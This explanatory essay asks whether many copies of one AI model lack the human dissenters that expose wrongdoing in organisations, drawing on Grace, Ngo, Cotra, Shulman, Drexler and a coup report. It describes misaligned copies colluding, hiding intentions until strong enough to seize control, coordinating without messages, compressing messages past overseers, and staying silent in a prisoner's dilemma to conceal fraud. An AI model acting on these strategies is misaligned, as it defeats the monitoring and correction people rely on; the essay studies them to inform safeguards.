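# Whether many copies of one AI lack the dissenters that help contain bad actors in large groups of humans

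## The question and the ideas it needs

Large organisations find it hard to do wrong in secret, partly because they consist of many different people. Suppose the head of a bank decides to open accounts that customers never asked for and charge fees on them. To be large enough to justify the risk, the scheme needs perhaps 1,000 employees: sales staff to open the accounts, clerks to file the forms, programmers to keep the accounts out of the audit, and managers to deal with complaints. These people have different upbringings, debts, friends and consciences. Most may go along, but a few will refuse, some will quietly look for another job, and somebody may call the regulator. Those who refuse, defect or inform are dissenters, meaning members of a group who will not go along with what the group is doing.

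Now suppose that the bank gives the same work to 1,000 copies of one artificial intelligence (AI) model. If the model tends to open the accounts when a manager tells it to, the bank has no obvious reason to fear copy number 612 more than copy number 1. If the model tends to refuse, the bank may have no staff for the scheme. Much now depends on one set of tendencies rather than on the separate characters of a thousand people. The open questions are whether that change removes a safeguard and how much people relied on it.

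The question grows out of a hopeful argument about AI. People mostly live safely among selfish individuals and selfish firms, some of them far more powerful than any ordinary citizen, so perhaps they could also live safely among selfish AI systems. Katja Grace worked out one form of this comparison in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). She took the standard argument for expecting catastrophe from AI and applied it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from those of people in general. A firm that only maximises revenue, for example, may prosper for a time and then use its influence in ways that plainly harm society. Corporations also have capacities far beyond those of a single person, so by the same reasoning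 they should end up in control of the future. Yet people do not generally regard the problems corporations cause as "existentially deadly", and Grace concluded that the argument proves too much.

Grace anticipated the reply that corporations may fail to destroy the world because they are "made of humans", who can rein them in somewhat, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. She answered that the argument about AI would then have to mention these differences and show that they separate AI systems from firms. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

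*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objected to her choice of comparison because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, whether their members are people or AI systems. The human record looks much less comforting when governments are the comparison, since they have committed the worst organised crimes in history and people carried them out.

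The phrase "made of humans" also covers at least two ways that human staff can restrain an organisation. Employees share many values, so nearly all of them would balk at poisoning a city. They also differ in what they will tolerate, so someone may refuse to go along with a wrong that most of them would accept. Copies of a well-made AI model might have the same basic decency without differing in what they tolerate. It is harder to say how much human safety has depended on these differences alone, and Grace's comparison does not settle it.

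### What copies have in common

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to its input. Copies of a model are roughly like a navigation app on a thousand phones. Every phone has the same map and rules, but drivers get different directions because they start from different places.

A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. When two customers write to a bank's chat assistant at the same moment, each is dealing with a separate copy. Copies share weights but may have different instructions, tasks and histories. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most kinds of human intellectual work. In a 2020 essay, *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo pointed out that even a developer that trains only one AGI will want to copy it many times to get more work out of it, and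 will gain further by letting the copies share what they learn. Ngo thought the members of such a collective might have different goals even if they started out identical, and that this would probably make the collective less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal ability. He allowed that competition between the members could have the opposite effect and push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

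A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* ranks AI systems from most to least alike: sessions that are identical bit for bit, sessions that branched from a shared memory, sessions that run on the same network but share no memory, networks where one was made by training the other further, and systems with different designs. The word "copy" applies only to the first three, where the network is the same. The bank's 1,000 AI workers would typically belong to the third, since they have the same weights but no shared memory.

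Such copies differ mainly in their context, which is everything a copy has been given or has written in its session, including messages from other copies. A change of context can reverse what a model does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but should refuse a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a sister. The weights are the same in both sessions. A business that builds a product on Claude may also give it another name and personality ("Aria from TechCorp") and confine it to certain tasks, but may not tell it to abandon its core principles. These passages describe intended behaviour, which actual behaviour may not match, but context affects what other models do too. In the bank, a copy that drafts cheerful letters to customers may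 see nothing wrong, while a copy that matches fees against signatures can see the evidence.

Chance adds some further variety. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program that runs the model picks among the likely ones at random. Because of this step, called sampling, a person who asks a chatbot twice for a kitten's name may get Biscuit the first time and Olive the second. Two copies with the same weights and the same context can therefore respond differently, and a refusal that is rare in any one session may occur in at least one of a thousand.

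A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as handing in lost wallets. A model's dispositions come from its weights, and its context determines which of them come into play. Anthropic says that so many people send Claude similar messages that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices", which bears directly on the bank. Anthropic gives the example of 1,000 users who all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or worried about safety, but a few may mean harm, so Claude needs the way of responding that is best across all of them. Claude should refuse the most dangerous requests even if only one asker in a million would misuse the help. If a human pharmacist misjudges such a question, the pharmacist across the road may judge better, but a misjudgement in a model's weights can recur wherever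 the same question arises.

Members of a group have correlated dispositions if knowing how one of them acts helps you predict how the others will act. For example, in a chain that dismisses any cashier who sells alcohol without checking ages, a teenager who has tried one till can guess what will happen at the next. Monoculture is the same problem on the scale of a society, where many people or organisations rely on one system or on systems that fail in the same ways. Similarly, a district that plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one blight. Copies of an AI that share weights are likely to have correlated dispositions, but they can still act differently, because a disposition such as "object when the figures look false" has no effect in a copy that never sees the figures. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the correlation is in practice.

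### Shared and self-centred goals

Copies can also have the same goal in two different senses. Two parents who want medicine for a sick child have a shared goal, because the same outcome satisfies both of them. Two applicants for a single job may both say "I want to get this job" and still be rivals, because "I" refers to a different person each time. Their goals are self-centred, meaning that each goal refers to the person who holds it. Among AI copies, "the bank's accounts balance" would be a shared goal, and "my task succeeds" a self-centred one. Training can therefore give every copy an identically worded self-centred goal and leave the copies with reasons to compete.

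This matters for dissent because people inform on their colleagues out of self-interest as well as conscience. A clerk may report a fraud for a reward, for a lighter sentence or to get rid of a rival, and the report still helps the regulator. Copies of an AI could in principle have such motives if their goals were self-centred, but they would have much less to gain by betraying one another if they shared a goal.

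Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes the extreme case. It considers software that closely emulates human brains, which its owners could copy cheaply and whose copies would then diverge. Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would still favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a copy would accept deletion if that benefited the group, and threats or bribes aimed at it alone would have little effect. The argument shows how a shared goal could affect a group of copies, but language models are not emulations of human brains, so it leaves open whether copies of current models have such a goal.

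### What dissenters do

Dissent works in several ways, and they need very different numbers of people.

Refusal deprives a plot of workers, but it stops the plot only if enough people refuse or if the plotters cannot replace someone who does. A bank that loses five clerks out of 1,000 can hire five more. AI workers may be even easier to replace. The manager can close the session, open another and reword the request, and the new copy will have no information about the refusal unless someone has recorded it and passed it on. Anthropic anticipates a related trick, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and suggests that thinking in terms of broad policies can help Claude deal with it.

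Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the *California Law Review*, notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares this refusal to that of a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters" and an employee who will not break antitrust law. The article describes this as a framework that people normally reserve for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. But human soldiers decide individually, so one may refuse when others do not. Copies of Claude share the same weights, so whether training instils this disposition or fails to, the result would affect every copy.

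A whistleblower is a dissenter who tells someone outside the group, or someone with authority over it, about wrongdoing. A single clerk with the right documents can end a fraud that 999 others were content to continue, if she can reach someone with the power to act and that person believes her. AI copies may be willing to expose a fraud but unable to do so. A copy that can communicate only with the manager who ordered the fraud can object, but it has no one else to tell.

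Resistance means active opposition, such as a strike, a mutiny or a mass demonstration. It usually takes many people, each of whom must expect the others to join in. Copies that could talk to one another might organise well against a crooked manager, but the same ability would let them organise against an honest one.

### Disloyal copies and obedient copies

That difficulty points to two cases that people often conflate when discussing AI. In one, the copies are misaligned, meaning their goals or dispositions conflict with what developers and users intend. At the bank, the copies divert money for their own ends, without anyone ordering them to, and conceal it from honest managers. Collusion is this sort of cooperation among AI copies or models against the wishes of the people they work for. The dissenter who would help is a copy that refuses to go along and tells the managers.

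In the other case, the copies do exactly what a human tells them, and the human is the danger. He may be the banker from the opening example or a general planning a coup. The copies do work that clerks or soldiers could once have refused to do. The useful dissenter would be a copy that disobeys him or a person whose cooperation he needs.

A remedy for one case can make the other worse. A model that always obeyed its operator would never collude against that operator, but it would be an ideal accomplice for a would-be dictator. A model that overrode its operator whenever its conscience objected would be a poor accomplice, but everyone would have to trust its conscience. Grace's comparison applies to misaligned copies, because she compares the AI system to the selfish firm. When a human leads obedient copies, the firm is still the selfish party and the copies are its staff.

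One case may also lead to the other. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, one participant argued that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. The same participant noted that if the systems did hand power to the plotter, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. No such coup has happened, so the argument rests on reasoning alone. It implies a risk to the plotter too, since the people he replaced with AI because they might refuse to help might also have warned him about the AI.

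There are three main views. The first is that replacing humans with copies of a single AI removes the protection that human variety provides. The second is that people can divide copies, by giving them different information, separate tasks or self-centred goals, so that some will report the others. The third is that sameness can help, because once training has instilled a disposition to refuse, every copy has it. Supporters of these views disagree about how likely a group of copies is to contain a dissenter and how far dissent has actually contained human wrongdoing. They also disagree about how alike copies act, whether copies report or stop one another, and whether a mixture of different models could supply the missing variety.

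## The view that copies of one AI remove the protection of human variety

Any of a thousand employees might object to a fraud, but a thousand copies of one model may all respond the same way, leaving only one chance of an objection. Several authors have argued for parts of the view that this is a serious loss. The strongest form of the argument has six premises.

1. Developers will run the most capable AI systems as many copies of one model, or of a few models that they have built in much the same way.
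2. Such copies have strongly correlated dispositions, so if one of them will take part in a wrong, nearly all of them will.
3. Whoever plans the wrong, whether a person or the copies themselves, therefore does not have to win over strangers one at a time.
4. The copies have little reason to inform on one another, because they want the same outcome or because they gain more by dealing with each other than with people.
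5. Human dissenters have done much to contain selfish leaders and organisations.
6. Nothing else will do the dissenters' work once copies have taken their places.

If all six are true, a society that hands its work to copies loses a protection it has long relied on. Grace's comparison would then fail, because much of firms' restraint would come from staff whom an AI system does not need.

### Why copies may be loyal or disloyal together

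Since 2020, alignment researchers have debated an argument about homogeneity that bears on the first two premises. Homogeneity means how alike the AI systems in use will be, especially whether they will all be aligned or all be misaligned.

Proponents of this view argue that training an advanced model should take far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has finished training will already have enough computers to run many copies. Fine-tuning the model for a new job, which means training it a little further on examples of that job, should also cost much less than training another model from scratch. Most organisations will therefore rent an existing model. A few, such as a government that refuses to depend on another state's AI, will build their own, but they will probably copy a method that has already worked because a failed training run would cost so much. Developers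 will also use each generation of models to help build the next, which may inherit the old models' alignment or misalignment. Reckless newcomers will be able to afford such models only later, when the leaders have moved well ahead.

Military history gives this some support. Competitors who want the same thing at the same time often settle on similar designs. The Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero fought on opposite sides of the Second World War, yet all three were metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. The Manhattan Project was one exception, developing two kinds of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better. The degree of similarity also depends on what one compares, since fighter planes of one period look alike but vehicles in general do not.

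If AI systems turn out alike in alignment, people cannot count on having a loyal AI when another proves disloyal. The systems could also cooperate easily, since they would have similar designs or even the same weights.

Early warnings would also become rarer. A disloyal AI that is the only one of its kind has reasons to act too soon, because a rival with other goals may act first or the developer may replace it with a model that has different goals. A hasty attempt gives people a chance to notice the danger. If the rivals and successors share its goals, the AI loses much less by waiting, and all the copies can act at the same moment. Developers would then need to get alignment right in the first advanced system, because they could not rely on seeing it fail and correcting it. AI could be homogeneous in this way even if it improved slowly and many organisations controlled it.

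Critics doubted that similar methods would produce similar alignment. Developers may share algorithms but fine-tune their models on very different data, and a model's alignment may depend heavily on that data. Defenders replied that fine-tuning a very general model mostly determines which task it does, and does not change whether it is really trying to do what people want. In the bank example, if all 1,000 workers run on identical weights, they have no differences in fine-tuning that could lead some of them to dissent. If the bank fine-tunes one version for lending and another for audit, its workers are no longer all strict copies, and the auditors might object to something the lenders accept.

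The sharpest disagreement was about whether there would be warnings before a disaster. One critic argued that similarity among AI systems does not by itself imply a sudden failure. For people to see no sign of trouble beforehand, the systems as a group would have to go from barely managing any deception to deceiving perfectly, and their similarity does not explain such a jump. People often get caught deceiving one another, and an AI's disloyalty could likewise come to light if it bungled a plan, if it acted early to avoid replacement, if researchers demonstrated it, or if another AI exposed it. The critic thought homogeneity made only exposure by another AI less likely.

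A defender answered with the example of a mutiny. Discontent on a ship may grow gradually, but sailors who plan to seize it keep quiet until they are strong enough, so the captain may have no warning. AI systems might likewise learn to hide their intentions, and to judge when they could win, before they were able to win. The critic accepted that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but expected smaller betrayals before it, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. The critic put the chance of a major incident, such as an AI secretly blowing up an enemy building, at 60 per cent, and the chance of a failed takeover attempt at 20 per cent. These personal estimates assumed that progress was gradual and that developers had not yet solved the problem.

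The argument requires only that people lose one source of warning when no AI with different dispositions is there to give it. This is weaker than the claim that no warning will come, which the copies' similarity alone does not show.

### Recruiting strangers and running copies

A human plotter has to reveal part of the plan before learning whether the listener will join. Suppose the head of the bank needs fifty managers for the false accounts, and each manager has a one in fifty chance of going to the regulator when asked to join. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or about 36 per cent, so the scheme will probably come out before it starts. Plotters know this, so they keep their groups small, prefer relatives and old friends, and tell each member as little as they can. These precautions also limit what a plot can do.

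With copies, the banker can put the question to just one of them. If the other forty-nine would answer exactly as it does, the risk of exposure is about 2 per cent instead of 64, because he needs one willing model that he can run fifty times rather than fifty willing people. The gap shrinks as the copies become less alike, and copies that see different documents may well answer differently.

One AI could have a great many copies. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, by rewarding it for results that people rate highly. Alex learns to look obedient while people control its rewards. Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on scientific research, and they advance so quickly that its staff can follow events about as well as someone from 1700 could follow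 a sped-up film of the next three centuries. Eventually the copies can gain more by seizing control than by pleasing people. They don't need to build up a force first, because Magma is already running them in large numbers and has given them internet access.

Cotra simplified the story on purpose. She assumed that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She thought several specialised models would be more likely to divide the work. Her story therefore shows what could happen if the copies act as one party, but real companies might not depend so heavily on one model.

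A rough calculation based on Cotra's earlier estimates of computing costs assumes that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual job a person can do arrives around 2036. The computing power that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the United States armed forces and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. *AGIs as collectives* uses an analogy to explain why numbers matter even if no copy is a genius. Humans became trouble for chimpanzees because millions of people learned from each other, not because one person was very clever.

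Similarity could also help copies that are themselves plotting. A clerk who wonders whether a colleague would join a conspiracy has to guess or ask, and asking is dangerous. A copy can consider what it would do in another copy's place, and its answer should be more reliable than a clerk's guess about a colleague. Two copies might even settle on the same plan without exchanging a message, leaving an auditor nothing to intercept. This works only if a copy can predict its own behaviour well and can guess what the other copy has seen.

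Human plotters may also change their minds over time. A manager who agreed to the scheme in January may lose her nerve in June, when she meets a pensioner ruined by the fees. Shulman described how the owner of brain emulations could avoid this. The owner would save an emulation when its loyalties were known, put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and use only a version that passed. After a short time, the owner would replace each working copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change its values. Anyone who runs a language model can do something similar by opening a new session.

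### Why copies might not betray one another

A prosecutor who offers a lighter sentence to the first conspirator to talk relies on the conspirators' self-interest. An AI copy that wants only the plot's success has no reason to take such an offer, and it may accept deletion if it expects other copies to finish the work.

Shulman argued that a mind could calmly accept its own end for several reasons. It might not regard deletion as death. Some people think that they would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted this view or leaned towards it, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman noted that the survey asked about a person's successor, not a copy living alongside the original. A copy could also believe that deletion was death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may die for her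 country. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to make its future copies care about one another, because if it cares equally about two of them, it does best when neither will sacrifice the other for its own gain.

This would change deterrence between states as well as within a gang. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy an enemy by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Citizens who cared about their own lives would see the attack as a disaster, but members of a superorganism could see the losses as ordinary deletions, since new hardware would soon let them replace the dead.

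In his 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the idea to intelligent software in general, not only emulated brains, because any such program is easy to copy. This wider version still depends on competition favouring programs that sacrifice themselves. But a language model's goals depend on how its developer trains it, and the developer may not want to produce a superorganism.

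*Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to the 2010 paper, disputes how much shared values would achieve. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, for example because they know different things. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also come to value different things, and finding and correcting every such change could take a lot of work. Nature and human history suggest that loyalty is easier to maintain within one body or one firm than across a species or a nation. The reply grants that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than others, but sees no reason to expect this to unite a whole civilisation. This is a strong answer to fears of a single worldwide superorganism, but a weaker one to the bank example, where a thousand copies with the same training need only keep quiet about one fraud.

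The case does not depend entirely on shared goals either. In 2004 Mark Waser proposed that several friendly AI systems should watch over each other. If one of them adopted a change to its goals that later proved catastrophic for people, three others that had not made the change could outvote it. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: One or more AIs??*, with the example of two AI systems, one that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staples. If they are about equally strong, they may divide the solar system between them to avoid a damaging fight. Both do better if they also divide whatever people are using. Humans who make laws to keep the peace tend to extend them to others because they have an instinct for fairness, which these two systems would lack. Yudkowsky concluded that getting a thousand AI systems to treat people humanely is much the same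 problem as getting one to do it.

Waser and Yudkowsky were describing different dangers. A second opinion is valuable in Waser's example because the systems all wish people well and one has made a mistake, but Yudkowsky's systems care nothing for people, so their opinions are useless to us however much they differ. The bank's whistleblower resembles Waser's systems, because she acts on a concern for customers that many of her colleagues share but ignore. Variety protects people only when some members of the group have a motive to take the outsiders' side. Yudkowsky's example therefore supports the fourth premise, but it also suggests that much of what people value in human variety is the decency most humans share.

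### When a person gives the orders

The discussion so far has mostly been about copies that have bad intentions themselves. But a dictator or a crooked banker only needs copies that obey him, even if they have no bad intentions of their own.

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Such weapons would choose targets and fire without human intervention, and they would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". Because it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons did, the law would also be less able to deter future crimes. The call concerned civilians in armed conflict, but the reasoning applies equally to a government that turns its weapons on its own people. A conscript facing a crowd may recognise a neighbour, fear a trial after the regime falls, or be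 unable to pull the trigger. A ruler who orders troops to fire has to consider that some may refuse and others may join them, but he would not have to plan for this with obedient weapons.

In this example, however, the ruler benefits more from the drones' obedience than from their sameness. A thousand drones of different designs would be just as useful to him if they all fired on command. Sameness makes obedience easier to obtain, since he can test or retrain one model instead of winning over a whole army. Sameness could also work against him if the model refuses, as Anthropic wants Claude to.

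Besides soldiers, a regime needs clerks to draw up lists, police to make arrests and officials to move money, and any of them can lose a file or warn a friend. Shulman pointed out that a government could fill all these posts with copies of a few saved emulations and so have "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". It might even assign one copy to watch every other resident. He thought a government could use the same uniformity to enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or uphold a liberal constitution, but it could also make a totalitarian government permanent.

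Staffing an organization with copies of one AI could be attractive for economic reasons, even if nobody wanted a dictatorship. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argued that size brings companies many savings, but that their growth is limited because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, partly because they want different things. Managers have to monitor staff, audit accounts and guard against employees who put themselves first. Dai argued that a company would avoid almost all the costs of conflicting values, and could grow far larger, if every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive intended. A state might go further and place its whole economy under copies of one AGI, perhaps one that served a "supreme leader", to out-compete countries that refused to do so.

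*What fully automated firms will look like* makes a similar prediction about Google, where copies of an AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace its 30,000 middle managers. These copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one vision. Such a firm would not have what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue interests other than their employer's.

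Both predictions are about efficiency, which makes them more worrying for anyone who relies on dissent. An employee who pads her expenses and one who reports the firm's false accounts are both acting against the chief executive's wishes. A firm that replaces its staff with copies of one AI to stop the padding also removes the person who would have reported the accounts. It may lose this protection without anyone deciding to remove whistleblowers, and competition may then push more scrupulous firms to replace their staff too.

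The report *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, addresses the political danger. A coup with human staff needs officers who will pass on orders and technicians who will keep the power and telephones running. If copies of one AI do that work, the plotters need to control the AI and perhaps need help from the few people who train it, guard its weights and run its computers. Dissent by those few would still matter, but a dozen people are much easier to choose, watch and bribe than ten thousand.

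### Which premises are empirical

The prediction that developers will rely on many copies of a few models is empirical. Whether it holds depends on the costs of training and running models, whether specialised models outperform general ones, and whether governments or customers insist on variety.

The premise that copies have correlated dispositions is also empirical. Part of it follows from what a copy is, but no one can tell from identical weights alone how a thousand copies with different contexts will respond to the same fraud.

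The central point of the recruitment argument is conceptual. If all the copies would give the same answer, a plotter who knows one answer knows them all. Tests are needed to show how close real copies come to this and how well one copy can predict another.

Another conceptual point is that an agent gains nothing by betraying a plot if it wants only the plot's success and betrayal makes success less likely. But a shared goal may not ensure silence. A copy that wants the bank to prosper might report the fraud because it expects the regulator to find out anyway and impose a larger fine if no one reports it. Whether the copies share goals, and whether they would agree on how to pursue them, are empirical questions.

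The claim that human dissenters have contained the powerful is historical, and someone could accept everything above about copies but still think that dissent rarely stopped anyone. The final premise is a forecast about what people will do. Developers might keep humans in key posts, assign some copies to check the rest, or train every copy to refuse. The argument succeeds only if such measures are absent or protect people less well than the dissenters did.

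## The views that copies can be divided and that sameness can help

There are two replies to the fear that using copies of one AI removes the safeguard dissenters provide. One is that copies with the same weights can still have different goals and information, so a careful designer can arrange for some of them to report the others. This mainly addresses the risk of disloyal copies. The other is that copies do act alike, but this is an advantage because if a model refuses to help with a crime, every copy will refuse. This mainly addresses the risk of corrupt bankers and generals who want obedient staff.

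### Why shared weights need not make a shared agent

Suppose the bank scores each copy on its own work and closes the sessions of the worst tenth every night. Suppose also that training has given every copy the goal "my session continues". Copy 12 and copy 612 then have identically worded goals, but copy 612 is safer whenever somebody closes copy 12. If copy 612 notices copy 12 moving customers' money, it has a selfish reason to tell the managers. This relies only on rivalry between the copies, so it can work even if none of them is decent, just as police can pay criminals to inform on each other.

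Training partly determines whether copies become rivals or teammates. Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* contrasts a group of AGIs with one large AGI built from many modules. A developer trains the modules together on one objective, so they adapt closely to each other, whereas the members of a group learn separately and cooperate only as far as it suits each of them. Ngo also expected teamwork to be hard to train, because a score for the whole group does not show which member earned it. An agent that begins to learn a useful skill may at first get in its partners' way, which lowers the group's score and trains the agent to stop trying. A developer who copies one AGI a thousand times may therefore not get a disciplined team. The same difficulty could hinder a developer who needed to retrain a group that had gone wrong.

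Different roles and histories can make copies diverge further. After a month of work, an auditor copy's context is full of suspicious transfers and instructions to find more, while a sales copy's is full of targets and friendly customers. Some researchers describe a language model as a simulator that can produce many different characters, depending on the text it receives. On this view, running on the same weights may not make an auditor loyal to an embezzler, because they are different characters.

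This may overstate how much a role can change. One forecaster expects companies to adapt a general model to each job, but is not sure whether they will rely more on retraining or on instructions. If they rely more on instructions, he thinks the model's deepest values will probably still come from its original training. The natural factions would then be all the copies of one company's model against all the copies of another's, and the copies within each faction would behave more like a hive than a crowd of individuals. Retraining the model separately for each job might produce smaller factions, but he is not enthusiastic about this as a safety measure because it relies on a long chain of assumptions.

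### Denying copies the conditions for collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that designers can prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that collusion needs certain conditions and that a designer can withhold them. He therefore rejects the common assumption that several AI systems much cleverer than humans would inevitably join forces against us.

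Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. It is easier still if they all know they are in this situation and the plot can survive a few defections. In Drexler's proposal, the designer reverses as many of these conditions as possible.

The bank could do this with its payments by having five copies check each large payment and letting any one of them stop it, so that a plot would need all five. It could have one checker compare signatures and another look for signs of fraud, and score both on the errors they find in other copies' work. It could make copies communicate through short fixed forms, and open a new session for each payment so that no copy could repay a favour or punish a betrayal. It could also hide from each checker which others would see the same payment. A copy that wanted to approve a false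 transfer would then have to rely on four copies it could not identify, with no way to enforce an agreement.

Drexler argues that these arrangements also make commercial sense, because competing proposals give a manager better options, critics catch honest mistakes, and a model that carries no memories between jobs gives more consistent results. For large projects, he recommends that some AI systems propose plans, humans choose between them with advice from other systems, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. The arrangement can then be more trustworthy than any of its parts, just as a bank can be safer if it requires two signatures than if it relies on either signer alone.

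Copies fail one of Drexler's conditions because they are as similar as AI systems can be. Defenders of the approach accept that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, so a designer should treat agreement among a hundred copies as one opinion. They argue that other restrictions still work. Two copies cannot share a new fact if no message can pass between them, and they cannot time a joint attack if neither can see a clock. An auditor can also save a copy's state, question it, then restore that state and question it again with one detail changed. The restored copy does not remember the earlier questioning, so the auditor can have thousands of chances to surprise it.

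Ngo suggested that limiting how much AGIs can send each other would make the group easier to understand, since they would have to put their thoughts into some standard language. A reader objected in a comment on *AGIs as collectives* that AGIs with little room to communicate would compress their messages. Well-compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them, so the messages could carry less information and still be harder to read.

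The broadest objection to Drexler is that very intelligent systems would find a way around any such scheme. One critic argued that if twenty AI systems much cleverer than people would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect people to trick them into betraying each other. The systems could predict each other's reasoning, but people could not predict it well enough to be useful partners. Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so a critic would have to show that every arrangement fails, not just give examples of bad ones. The logic is sound, but it is of limited help to a bank that needs to know whether its own arrangement works. A sympathetic critic made this point and added that collusion between copies seemed fairly likely, with no known way to prevent it.

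The approach also faces practical objections. Companies want agents that can use the internet, where the agents can find many ways to exchange messages. Language models learn from much of the same text, so it is hard to keep one ignorant of how companies use AI. A single large model often does better than a committee of small specialised ones, and today's chatbots serve millions of people with copies of one general model. Another writer judged that Drexler's precautions would not cost very much, but a typical software developer would not pay for them unless many people were worried about collusion. The writer gave the approach a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

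Adding more copies does not always help either. It creates more possible informers, which makes a plot harder to keep secret, but it can also make a plot more powerful. Authoritarian rulers often purge their inner circles to keep them small, since a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Likewise, a bank with 1,000 AI workers could face a larger force if they all turned against it.

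### Whether an AI would conspire or inform

How easily AIs can be divided also depends on what an AI could gain from each side. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, imagines an AI trained to bake cakes. Because of a flaw in training, it really wants a strange sugar crystal that no human would care about. It likes cake a little, so it might keep baking. But it could also suggest to a steak-making robot that secretly wants protein crystals that they overthrow humanity and take half the Earth each. Or it could offer to help the humans against the steak robot in return for half the Earth. It might also explain exactly what had gone wrong in its training in return for a million dollars to spend on sugar crystals.

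Alexander thought the humans would often be the better partners. People all want slightly different things, but they mostly trade with each other instead of plotting murder, and the police stop many of the plotters. Slave revolts have usually failed, and the few that succeeded, such as Haiti's, mostly came when the slaveholders were already in trouble. Millions of AI systems planning a revolt would probably have to discuss it at length, which would give people a chance to notice. A sugar robot and a protein robot may also have no more reason to unite than communists and fascists do.

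The example gives less hope when both robots are copies. If one cake robot wants as many sugar crystals as possible to exist, the other does too, and neither has to give up half the Earth to win the other's help. They would be rivals only if each wanted to own the crystals itself. Alexander acknowledged part of this problem. He found the prospect of hundreds of millions of copies talking to each other at inhuman speed more worrying, and thought they would be harder to bargain with.

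Rivalry alone does not ensure that AI systems will inform on each other, either. Suppose each of two copies has the goal of sole control of the bank's money, and the managers will shut both down unless they work together. If control is worth 1 to a copy and lack of control is worth 0, cooperating and later tossing a coin for the money has an expected value of 0.5 for each copy, while a shutdown is worth 0 to both. A copy would be indifferent between the two only if its rival's win counted as −1, which would make the coin toss worth 0 as well. For this reason, some people have suggested building pairs of AI systems with exactly opposed goals, but developers cannot set a model's goals with anything like that precision.

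Another suggestion is an amnesty, in which a government or company would promise a misaligned AI a generous reward, perhaps its own data centre with free electricity, for admitting its real goals. Among copies, one confession would be especially valuable, because people could then withdraw every session of the same model and look for the fault. An AI that expected to take over the world would not accept the offer, but a weaker one that expected to spend its existence under close supervision might. It would have to believe the promise, however, and a frightened public might not let an AI that had admitted to being misaligned keep its reward.

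### The prisoner's dilemma between duplicates

The best objection to the view that copies can be divided is that they may protect each other even when each cares only about itself. Suppose copy 12 and copy 612 have together hidden some false accounts. The managers question them at the same moment, in separate sessions and with the same words. Each copy cares only about how many more days its own session will run. If both stay silent, the managers lose interest and each copy runs for three more days. If both inform, each runs for one. If only one informs, it gets five days as a reward and the managers close the other at once.

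| | Copy 612 stays silent | Copy 612 informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 12 stays silent** | 3 days each | Copy 12 gets 0, copy 612 gets 5 |
| **Copy 12 informs** | Copy 12 gets 5, copy 612 gets 0 | 1 day each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people who both do badly because each follows self-interest. Copy 12 gets more days by informing, whatever copy 612 does. It gets five instead of three if copy 612 stays silent, and one instead of none if copy 612 informs. The same is true for copy 612, so both inform and the bank learns about the accounts.

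Copy 12 could instead notice that copy 612 has the same weights and has just received the same question, so copy 612 will probably reach the same conclusion. Then it can ignore the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently. That leaves three days each or one day each, so both copies stay silent without having exchanged a message.

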